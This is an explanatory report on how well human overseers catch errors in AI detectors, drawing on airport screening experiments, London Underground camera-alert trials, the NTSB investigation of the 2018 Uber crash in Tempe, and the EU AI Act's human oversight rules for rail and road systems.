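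Screeners were good at recognising wrong frames, so belief in the detector doesn't explain why they missed the knives. They may have stopped searching too early after dealing with the frame. An overseer can evidently judge an alarm correctly and still overlook something else because of it.

No group worked without a detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the frames did more good than harm overall.

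### Trust and experience

Screeners' answers about trust revealed little about how they used the detector. In the 2025 experiment, average trust was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 in all three groups, even though 91% of the detector's decisions were correct and one kind of error led some groups to miss knives. Because the detector was equally accurate in every group, this doesn't test whether trust rises with accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, trust had no significant correlation with how often screeners followed frames (r = −0.11) or relied on their absence, but with 59 people a weak correlation could have gone undetected. Screeners' behaviour in the 2020 experiment is better evidence, because it changed with the share of alarms that were real.

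Screeners recognise more without help as they gain experience. In an earlier pair of experiments at two airports, experienced screeners found complete bombs well without a detector, and the detector helped them only with bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find both. Staff at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with automation, so years of service may not fully explain the difference.

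Professionals were still vulnerable to misplaced frames, though perhaps less so than lay people. Huegli and colleagues cite a study in which students missed most of the knives when the detector marked the wrong place. However, the students saw greyscale images, while the professionals saw colour images, which make prohibited items easier to find. None of the three experiments included lay people for comparison.

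### Ten trespasses in 100,000 passages

Trespassing on a railway is much rarer than bombs were in these experiments. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera beside a line, and 10 of them step onto the track. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the trespasses and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the other people. On average, it will produce 9.5 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 9% of the alarms will be real (9.5 ÷ 109.5).

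Catching all ten trespasses would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 9%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless passages.

CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% of X-ray images at an airport checkpoint contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for tests. At 1%, about 4% of the alarms from a detector like those used in 2020 would be true, compared with 30% in the experiment. If screeners adjust to this lower share, they may dismiss even more true alarms at work than they did in the experiment.

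The rows below show what this could mean for a railway controller who had to confirm or dismiss each of the 109.5 trespass alarms. The first two assume a sensitivity of 1.3, about the same as the screeners had in 2022. The third assumes a much clearer picture and a sensitivity of 3.

| What the controller does | Real alarms confirmed, of 9.5 | False alarms confirmed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms about as many alarms as are real (d′ = 1.3) | 3.7 | 6 |
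| Confirms 95% of the real alarms (d′ = 1.3) | 9.0 | 63 |
| Confirms 95% of the real alarms (d′ = 3) | 9.0 | 9 |

The first controller dismisses almost six real trespasses. The second catches nearly all of them but may stop trains unnecessarily 63 times. Telling the first controller to be more careful would at best make them perform like the second, whereas a better camera or a second view of the track could make them perform like the third. A person on the track is probably easier to recognise than an explosive inside a laptop, so the third controller's performance may be realistic by day.

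Misses are even harder to catch, because only about one in 200,000 passages without an alarm would be a missed trespass. A controller can hardly be expected to find it by watching the screens.

### The trial at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) tested camera alerts at Willesden Green, an Underground station, from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. Software analysed images from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old, and sent alerts to the supervisors' computer and iPads. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists the events the software looked for, including people or animals on the track, people beyond the yellow line for more than 30 seconds, people leaning over the platform edge, falls, weapons, wheelchairs, litter and fare evasion.

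The system produced more than 44,000 alerts. About 25,000 were for later analysis only, mostly of fare evasion, and more than 19,000 went to supervisors, an average of 55 a day. These are some of the totals:

| Event | Alerts | What TfL reports |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a closed area | just over 7,000 | TfL stopped monitoring one gate because train drivers kept using it |
| Beyond the yellow line | 2,194 | Staff made more safety announcements |
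| On a bench for over ten minutes | 1,953 | One of several possible warning signs of self-harm |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | TfL switched this off because of many false alerts |
| Arms raised | 66 | No workplace violence reported during the trial |
| Weapons | 6 | No real weapons reported |

The totals include simulations, in which staff acted out events to train and test the software. The six weapon alerts presumably came from tests with a police firearms officer. Staff also simulated people on the track while the station was closed. TfL says the system alerted supervisors to customers on the track and in closed areas, and supervisors sent staff to help. Night supervisors asked TfL to switch off every alert except the one for people on the track while the station was closed.

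Some alerts were wrong. The software confused e-scooters with children's scooters, and direct sunlight on the cameras caused other errors. The software also reported parents and children going through a ticket gate together as fare evaders until TfL made it ignore people shorter than the gate.

Other alerts were correct but useless. The software reliably detected litter, including every abandoned newspaper and paper cup, which annoyed staff so much that TfL turned the alert off. The alerts about train drivers at the gate were also correct. An accurate detector can therefore still send supervisors too many alerts if the events it detects rarely need a response.

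TfL used "arms raised" as a stand-in for aggression because it didn't have enough training data to detect aggression itself. Supervisors who knew this could see why a waving passenger might set off an alert. For most other events, supervisors got a category and one or more images, but no reason for the alert.

### What supervisors' responses can show

Supervisors could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid without action, or invalid. TfL reports that supervisors acknowledged over 60% of alerts and recorded 1% as invalid. So TfL did count staff corrections, but 1% is not the system's false-alarm rate.

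If the 1% refers to all 19,000 alerts, supervisors marked about 190 as invalid. Bikes and scooters alone produced 644 alerts, and TfL describes many of those as false, so supervisors may have left many false alerts unmarked, although some of the 644 came from simulations. Someone else would have to review the images to establish how often the supervisors were right.

Staff also can't use the response buttons to report a miss, because a missed event produces no alert. For fare evasion, TfL's team watched hours of recordings, noted what the software had missed and used these cases to retrain it. The number of alerts then rose sharply, so the software had apparently been missing many cases.

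TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary. Some supervisors used it on every shift, others forgot their passwords, and a few did not want to use it. Responses to alerts declined towards the end. Some came hours or days late, so TfL set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour.

Supervisors acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, such as those for people beyond the yellow line or on a bench for a long time. TfL had based some of the time limits for these alerts on behaviour before past suicide attempts. But people also sit on benches to wait for a friend, and most of these alerts probably needed no response. Acknowledgement is also a poor measure of attention, since a supervisor could look at the camera image and make an announcement without acknowledging the alert.

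### Rail control rooms

Research on AI in control rooms has rarely dealt with railways. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 studies in detail, and two were about railways. Only 11 of the 25 involved users in assessing the system. The researchers searched for decision support and artificial intelligence in control rooms, so they may have missed studies that described trespass alarms in other terms.

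A newer trial at Custom House, on London's Docklands Light Railway, is closer to the worked example. Software monitors the rails for people and objects while ignoring the trains. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* reports that it alerts control-centre staff when they may need to intervene. BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* appeared a day after the rail safety investigator revealed that four Jubilee line trains had run over a man who died on the Underground. At the time, TfL was looking for other places to try the technology in the second half of 2025.

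Such a trial could measure how well controllers check alarms if TfL kept the footage of every alarm they dismissed and had someone review it without knowing the controllers' decision. It would also need a sample of footage without alarms, and staged trespasses while no trains are running, because real trespasses would be too rare to produce a reliable miss rate. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

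## The pedestrian classifier and the safety operator in the 2018 Tempe crash

Airport screeners and station supervisors get an alarm, but the operator of an automated test car may have to notice a software mistake without one and act within a few seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking down for most of that time.

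The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's recordings.

### From first detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with a laser scanner, radar, cameras and its own driving software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 44 mph (71 km/h). The road was dry and lit, and had no pedestrian crossing where Herzberg walked across.

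The distances in this table assume a speed of 43 mph, at which a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds. They match the two distances the NTSB gives, for 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, to within about a metre.

| Before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | other | standing still |
| 4.2 s | 81 m | vehicle | standing still |
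| 3.9 s | 75 m | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 73 to 52 m | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 29 m | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 23 m | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

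Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not place Herzberg in the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right. By the time it placed her fully in the car's lane 0.3 seconds later, the car could no longer steer around her.

### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

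To see what this loses, suppose a woman is 6.0 metres from the car's lane, then 5.3 metres half a second later, and 4.6 metres after another half second. She is walking at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in about 3.3 seconds. If the software relabels her now and discards the first two positions, it knows only that she is 4.6 metres away, which fits someone standing still just as well. (These numbers are invented.)

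The software changed Herzberg's label so often that it never had a long history from which to predict her path. Even when a label lasted for a moment, the prediction was wrong because the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist.

Even a correct pedestrian label might not have helped immediately. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software didn't assign pedestrians a goal unless they were near a crossing. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

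The NTSB writes that because Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. This explains why the system predicted the wrong path better than why it gave her the wrong label, since it could have recognized her as a pedestrian without assigning her a goal. It remains unclear why the software took her for a vehicle. The missing goal was part of the design, not a learned shortcut. Crosswalks are also relevant to predicting where people will walk, and the mistake was to make no allowance for people who cross elsewhere.

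### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back its braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

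If braking within these limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

When the software detected the emergency, stopping within 23 metres would have required braking at about 8 metres per second squared, which was over the limit. The car was 4 metres from Herzberg when the delay ended. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

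Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. At the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking immediately would still have hit her at about 34 mph, instead of the recorded 39 mph. If its braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. This calculation ignores any lag in the brakes and assumes that she was still in the car's path when it arrived.

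### What the operator could see

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the software first detected Herzberg, and looked up again about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The safety operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show no input from her at that time.

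The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and the operator could use it to report unusual events. The NTSB mentions no display of labels or predicted paths. The software also gave no signal when it began to hold back braking. So even an operator studying the tablet apparently could not have learned that the system had classified Herzberg as a vehicle or that it kept discarding its record of her movement. The alert did not help either, because the operator was already looking at the road when it sounded.

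### Whether an explanation could have helped in time

Even without an explanation, an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash. The NTSB estimates the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The estimate is a range because the car was still in a curve when the software first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact.

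The NTSB calculates that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. This estimate looks cautious, because the car had 74 metres left and needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph on that road surface. By these figures, the operator could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking fully.

Visibility was probably good enough too. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

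If the tablet had shown the label and predicted path, it would have switched for about a second between a vehicle moving along the left lane and an unknown object standing still. The operator would have had to read this, compare it with the road and conclude that the car was not going to brake. Anyone watching the road could see that a woman was walking towards the car's lane, which was reason enough to brake, and reading the explanation would only have taken the operator's eyes off her.

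It might have been more useful for the operator to know about the software's weakness beforehand. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks and taught them about the system's limitations. The NTSB does not report whether the operators learned that the software assigned no goal to such pedestrians.

A distracted operator needed an earlier warning more than an explanation. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems.

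Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation with a dummy on a test track, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

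The warning alone might have been enough for the operator to stop in time. She began to steer about a second after looking up. If she had braked fully within a second of a warning, she would have had about 29 metres left and needed 21 to stop. But someone looking at a phone would first have to look up, which would use some of that margin.

Uber could also have added a warning whenever an object's label changed. But if labels changed so often in ordinary driving that the warning sounded every few minutes for no good reason, operators might have ignored it, as airport screeners did with many of their detector's alarms.

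### What an auditor could have found in the recordings

An auditor examining recordings from before the crash one image at a time could easily have missed the more serious fault, which was in how the software connected successive detections. The software tracked Herzberg from first detection until impact, so a highlight like those in Müller's experiments would have marked her throughout. "Bicycle" is also an understandable label for a woman pushing one.

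An auditor could find it by replaying recordings and comparing each predicted path with what the object did next. For example, if the software predicted that an object would stand still, but the object was a metre closer to the lane a second later, the prediction was wrong. A computer can make this comparison without anyone labelling the images. The auditor could then sort the errors by size and check whether the largest ones tended to follow a change in the software's classification of the object.

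Suitable recordings probably existed. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. An auditor with a description of the design could also have found part of the problem by asking how the software predicted a pedestrian's movements where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB considers crossing outside a crosswalk a risk that Uber should have anticipated.

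This is easier to say in hindsight. Software under development makes many mistakes, and an auditor would have had to recognise that this one could kill someone. No experiment has established how likely an auditor was to do so.

Uber later replayed the crash by running its September 2018 software on the original sensor data. It reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. A replay like this can test changes without endangering anyone, but Uber used the crash that had prompted many of the changes. Recordings of other people crossing would have been a harder test.

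### The operator, the company and the software

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

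The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not include the software's design. The NTSB expects a system under development to fail, so it treats the software's wrong labels and path predictions as risks that Uber should have managed with other protections. Uber had instead removed some of these protections. It had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system, and in autumn 2017 it had removed the second operator, leaving one person to both watch the road and record unusual events.

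The remaining operator had driven the route 73 times and spent 152 hours in automated mode, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

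The NTSB does not assign legal blame, so criminal responsibility was a separate matter. Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that prosecutors filed no criminal charges against the company. The operator was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### Supervision after the crash

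Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with these changes:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier positions after a new label | discarded | kept |
| Pedestrians away from a crossing | no goal | crossing the road is a possible goal |
| Emergency braking | after one second, and only if it could prevent a collision | immediate, even if it can only soften the impact |
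| Volvo's warning and braking | off | on |
| Operators in the car | one | two |
| Checks on the operator's attention | recordings, rarely reviewed | a chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber reported that removing the braking delay had not led to more false alarms. But a car needs less than a third as much distance to stop at 25 mph as at 45 mph, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

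The new camera system, which checks where an operator is looking, would have directly addressed this operator's distraction. But an operator can watch the road without realising that the software has misjudged a pedestrian. The second operator provides another chance to notice the error.

According to the NTSB, Pennsylvania's testing guidance of July 2018 also called for a second person in the car above 25 mph, unless the developer showed it had an enhanced training plan for a single driver. Federal safety assessments were voluntary. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and having the road safety regulator check them, including how developers monitor their operators' attention.

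Some companies now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so Uber's procedures from 2018 and 2019 don't represent how all automated vehicles operate today. In driverless cars, no operator is ready to brake if the software misjudges someone's path, so developers have to find such errors in testing or rely on another automatic system to stop the car.

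## What European rules ask of the human overseer

When Uber tested its car in Tempe, federal safety assessments were voluntary, and the company could halve the crew that watched the road. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most of the oversight duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. These duties don't yet apply directly to trains and cars.

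### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It then lists five things that the system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour. For a person detector, this could include knowing that its training data included no images taken at night.

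Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. This duty is odd because someone can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider might try to satisfy the duty with a paragraph in the manual, although much of the bias probably comes from workload and time pressure, which the deployer controls. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of dismissing true alarms, which airport screeners made.

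The next ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This is the only item that directly concerns explanations, and it is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, operators interpret "dangerous" correctly if they know that it means a person is within a certain distance of a moving train. On a broader reading, they must also know what the classifier relied on. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example and doesn't require a heat map or any other particular explanation.

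Finally, overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a person detector on a train, this would also mean stopping the train or having a driver take over, because otherwise the train would keep running without anyone or anything looking for people.

For one use, remote biometric identification, the article requires two competent people to separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. There is no comparable procedure for a danger classifier.

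Two other articles support these duties. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations, the oversight measures and, where applicable, what information the system can provide to help explain its output. Under *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (Springlex, 2024), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a station supervisor would lack the authority if they were not allowed to stop a train, and would arguably lack the support if they received 55 alerts a shift and had no time to look at them.

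Article 14 covers operators' oversight of a system while it is in use, so it doesn't require anyone to make the classifier's reasons understandable to an auditor before approval. Auditors depend on the provider's technical documentation, which must be clear and complete enough for them to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

### Three systems that find people

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two main ways. The first applies to AI systems that are safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III. The EU changed both the scope and the dates in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

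| System | Where the Act places it | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector on a train | Annex I, Section B, through the directive on rail interoperability | No |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Annex I, Section B, through the regulations on vehicle approval and vehicle safety | No |
| Safety component in road-traffic management | Annex III, under critical infrastructure | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

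The first two answers follow from Article 2(2). For high-risk systems in Section B products, the amended version applies only the rule that classifies them, a new article on testing, and the Act's final provisions, which mostly amend other laws. The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore do not apply directly. For products under the rail directive, requirements for transparency and human oversight have to come through railway law. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are right that many railway applications fall into the high-risk category, but for these products the category does not by itself bring the strict requirements they describe.

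The amended Act's date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I applies to products in Section A of the annex, such as lifts and medical devices, and not to trains.

The third system could be software that watches a motorway through cameras and closes a lane when someone is walking on it. It is meant to prevent harm to people, so it fits the new definition of a safety component. Software that counts waiting pedestrians to shorten queues is harder to classify. The amendments, as they appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance or convenience, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If the queue software could turn the lights green for cars while someone was still crossing, it would count as a safety component.

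A provider can still argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system. For systems already on the market in December 2027, the duties apply only after a significant design change, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Public authorities run much of Europe's road traffic, so the 2030 deadline could cover many existing cameras.

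Annex III mentions road traffic but not rail traffic. A camera on a mast beside a railway line would probably fall under the rail directive if it were part of the approved rail system. If it were only an addition to a station's security cameras, as at Willesden Green, it might not be high-risk at all, even though the same software above a motorway would be. (Willesden Green itself is outside the EU.)

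### What the approval laws must take from the Act

Trains and cars had to pass demanding approval procedures long before the AI Act. A car manufacturer can't sell a new model until a national authority has approved the type, usually after a technical service has tested it. For emergency braking, these tests include driving towards a dummy pedestrian and measuring how much the car slows down. A separate approval for the pedestrian detector could duplicate or contradict this work, so lawmakers left the existing authorities in charge.

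The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) instead amends the approval laws, including the rail directive and the main vehicle regulations. When the European Commission adopts new detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. These amendments have applied since 27 July 2026.

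"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", and it matters only when the Commission writes new rules. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the sectoral laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". The commitment is firmer for machinery. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B too, but requires the Commission to write the corresponding AI requirements into machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

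The amendments to the approval laws require the Commission to consider the Act's requirements for the system, which are in Section 2 of its third chapter, but not Article 26, which is in Section 3. So the Commission has to consider whether a train's detector allows effective oversight, but it doesn't have to consider whether the railway assigns that oversight to people with enough training and authority. Railways' own rules on staff competence may fill part of this gap.

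The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of Section B products to check whether they meet Articles 8 to 15. Since Article 14 is among these, a railway could use such a trial to measure how well operators notice a detector's faults. But member states don't have to permit these trials or include a test of the operators in them.

### How a railway assesses a change

The *common safety method* is the EU's procedure for assessing the risk of changes to the railway. The *proposer*, often the manufacturer or the train operator, first decides whether a change is significant, considering for example how serious a failure could be and how new the technology is. Replacing a driver's watch over the track with a classifier is plainly a significant change.

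The proposer then defines the system, identifies what could go wrong and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already accepted as safe, or by estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body checks how the proposer has applied the method and reports on the result, but the proposer remains responsible for safety.

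Other bodies check the rest of the train. A notified body checks whether it meets the European technical specifications, and another body checks it against any national rules. The EU Agency for Railways then authorises the vehicle if it will run in several countries. If it will run in only one country, the national safety authority can authorise it instead.

This procedure is hard to apply to a classifier. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, railway standards don't yet cover the development and assurance of machine learning, apart from an annex that describes the difficulties in general terms. This makes it hard to rely on a code of practice. An explicit estimate needs a failure rate, which is hard to derive from a neural network's design. The remaining option is the comparison, for which the safe.trAIn project chose the human driver.

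### A target of one per cent

Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, translates the goal of a system "overall as good as driver" into a 1% chance of failing to detect an obstacle (failure on demand, or one minus recall). The project counted failures per obstacle rather than per hour because regional trains rarely meet obstacles.

If a train came upon a person on the track once in 10,000 hours (an invented rate), a system that missed 1% of these people would miss someone once in a million hours on average. That rate would belong in the lowest of the four safety levels that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list, and the strictest level allows less than a hundredth of it. Comparing the system with a driver avoids this problem, because drivers miss people too.

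Ten misses in 1,000 encounters wouldn't show that a system meets the target, because a system with a true miss rate of 1.5% could easily get that result by luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an assessor would have to see no more than four misses in 1,000 separate encounters, or none in 299. Repeated images of the same actor don't count as separate encounters.

A system could also be "overall as good" as drivers but differ from them in important ways. It could be better at spotting adults at dusk and worse at spotting small children, and still reach the same average. Drivers have different weaknesses, so one driver's weakness affects one train, whereas the same fault in a classifier would affect every train that used it.

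### Passing the test with a shortcut

Even a large test can't reveal a shortcut that works in all of its images. Suppose the staff at a test centre must wear orange vests near the track, and nearly all the training and test images come from there. The detector has learned to look for the vest. It finds almost everyone who wears one and misses half of those who don't. These are invented results for 1,000 people in the test images and 1,000 on an ordinary line:

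| | With vest | Missed | Without vest | Missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 998 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary line | 50 | about 0 | 950 | 475 | about 48% |

The detector passes with three misses, which satisfies even the stricter statistical criterion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result applies only to people at the test centre. Testing 10,000 more images from there would make the assessor more confident in the 0.3% miss rate, but wouldn't show how well the detector works on the ordinary line.

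An assessor could prevent this by specifying beforehand which conditions the test images must cover. In safe.trAIn, engineers start from a description of the conditions the train is meant to operate in. If that description includes people in ordinary clothes, two examples in 1,000 are obviously too few. But somebody has to think of clothing first, and perhaps nobody would think of a less obvious shortcut, such as the time of day at which the crew always filmed.

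### Checking the reasons in safe.trAIn

The project relied on more than recall. Zeller lists five parts of its safety argument: the development process, backup from different kinds of sensors and detectors, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. For the third part, a railway expert and a perception expert review whether the system "does the right things for the right reasons". Their review is very close to the auditor's task in the TU Dresden experiments.

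That review can be difficult. The project calculated concept scores for an obstacle-recognition network. In one layer, two concepts, a vehicle on the rails and a person on the rails, got identical scores for the class "obstacle". The presentation concludes that the class responds to a context they share.

The obvious candidate is the track. That could be a good sign, since the train has to stop for objects on the track, or a bad one, if the network relies on seeing rails around an object and fails when snow covers them. The scores don't show which is true, and Zeller lists the lack of clear guidelines for interpreting them as one of the method's drawbacks. An expert could test whether snow causes failures by using images of people on snow-covered track.

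Zeller and Schnitzer count lack of explainability among the problems that existing methods can address. They report that the project could not show it had dealt with several others, such as unreliability in rare cases, differences between synthetic and real images, and changes in the data over time. Neither publication describes a test of whether the reviewing experts would recognise a wrong reason. The safety argument therefore relies on experts for a task that lay participants did badly when the wrong reason was the background, and it is unknown how well experts would do it.

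### From legal wording to a measurement

Each ability in Article 14 could be turned into a test:

| The overseer must be able to | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand capacities and limits | Predict which new scenes the classifier will get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Judge cases with wrong outputs, compared with judging the same cases alone |
| Interpret the output | Tell explanations of flawed classifiers from those of sound ones, measured as d′ |
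| Disregard or override | Count justified and needless overrides |
| Stop the system | Measure the time from the first sign of a fault to a safe state |

The Act doesn't explicitly require any of these tests. Article 9 comes closest, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and thresholds and to ensure that the systems meet all the requirements in the same section, including effective oversight. A strict authority could argue that showing effective oversight requires testing the overseers, while a lenient one could accept a stop button, a manual and the written assessment of oversight measures that the technical documentation must already contain.

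The common safety method doesn't specify such a test either. It covers operational changes as well as technical ones, so if a proposer relies on an operator to catch the detector's mistakes, the assessment body can ask for evidence that operators catch them. But that evidence would be about mistakes in general, and an operator could catch many wrong outputs without ever noticing that a correct one rested on the wrong reason.

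Standards could settle much of this. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the final version requires tests with planted faults, providers will have to run them or show compliance another way, but few will do more than complete a checklist if that is all it requires.

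The standards are late, and the Official Journal text gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, though it doesn't single out oversight. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers.

### The dispute over mandatory oversight

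The best argument for mandatory oversight is that people can sometimes prevent harm, but only if they are given the means. An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car in Tempe. Without a legal duty, a company under pressure to save money may remove the second operator, the stop button or the time to look at an alarm. The duty also gives staff grounds to object when their employer makes their task impossible.

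Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, disputes that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving the impression that someone will catch the errors, and that they shift blame from agencies and developers to the human overseer.

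His argument applies to railways. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people on the track, and its developer claims that a remote operator will catch four out of five of those misses. The combined miss rate would then be 1%, and the system would meet the target. If the operator actually catches two out of five, as screeners did with missed bombs in one airport experiment, the rate is 3%, and a weak detector has been considered acceptable only because the developer overestimated the operator.

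The Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and data quality, and Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard for the risks that remain. Testing against these requirements should expose a detector that misses too many people. It offers much less protection against a classifier that relies on a shortcut, because such a classifier can pass the accuracy test. Overseers would then have to notice the shortcut themselves, and this seems to be the risk they are least able to recognise.

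Another reply is that Green studied policies for government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Those decisions often have no agreed right answer, and their outcomes may take years to appear, whereas an operator who looks at a clear picture of a track can see whether someone is on it. This difference supports having people check a detector's visible mistakes, but not a danger classifier's reasons, on which even experienced drivers may disagree.

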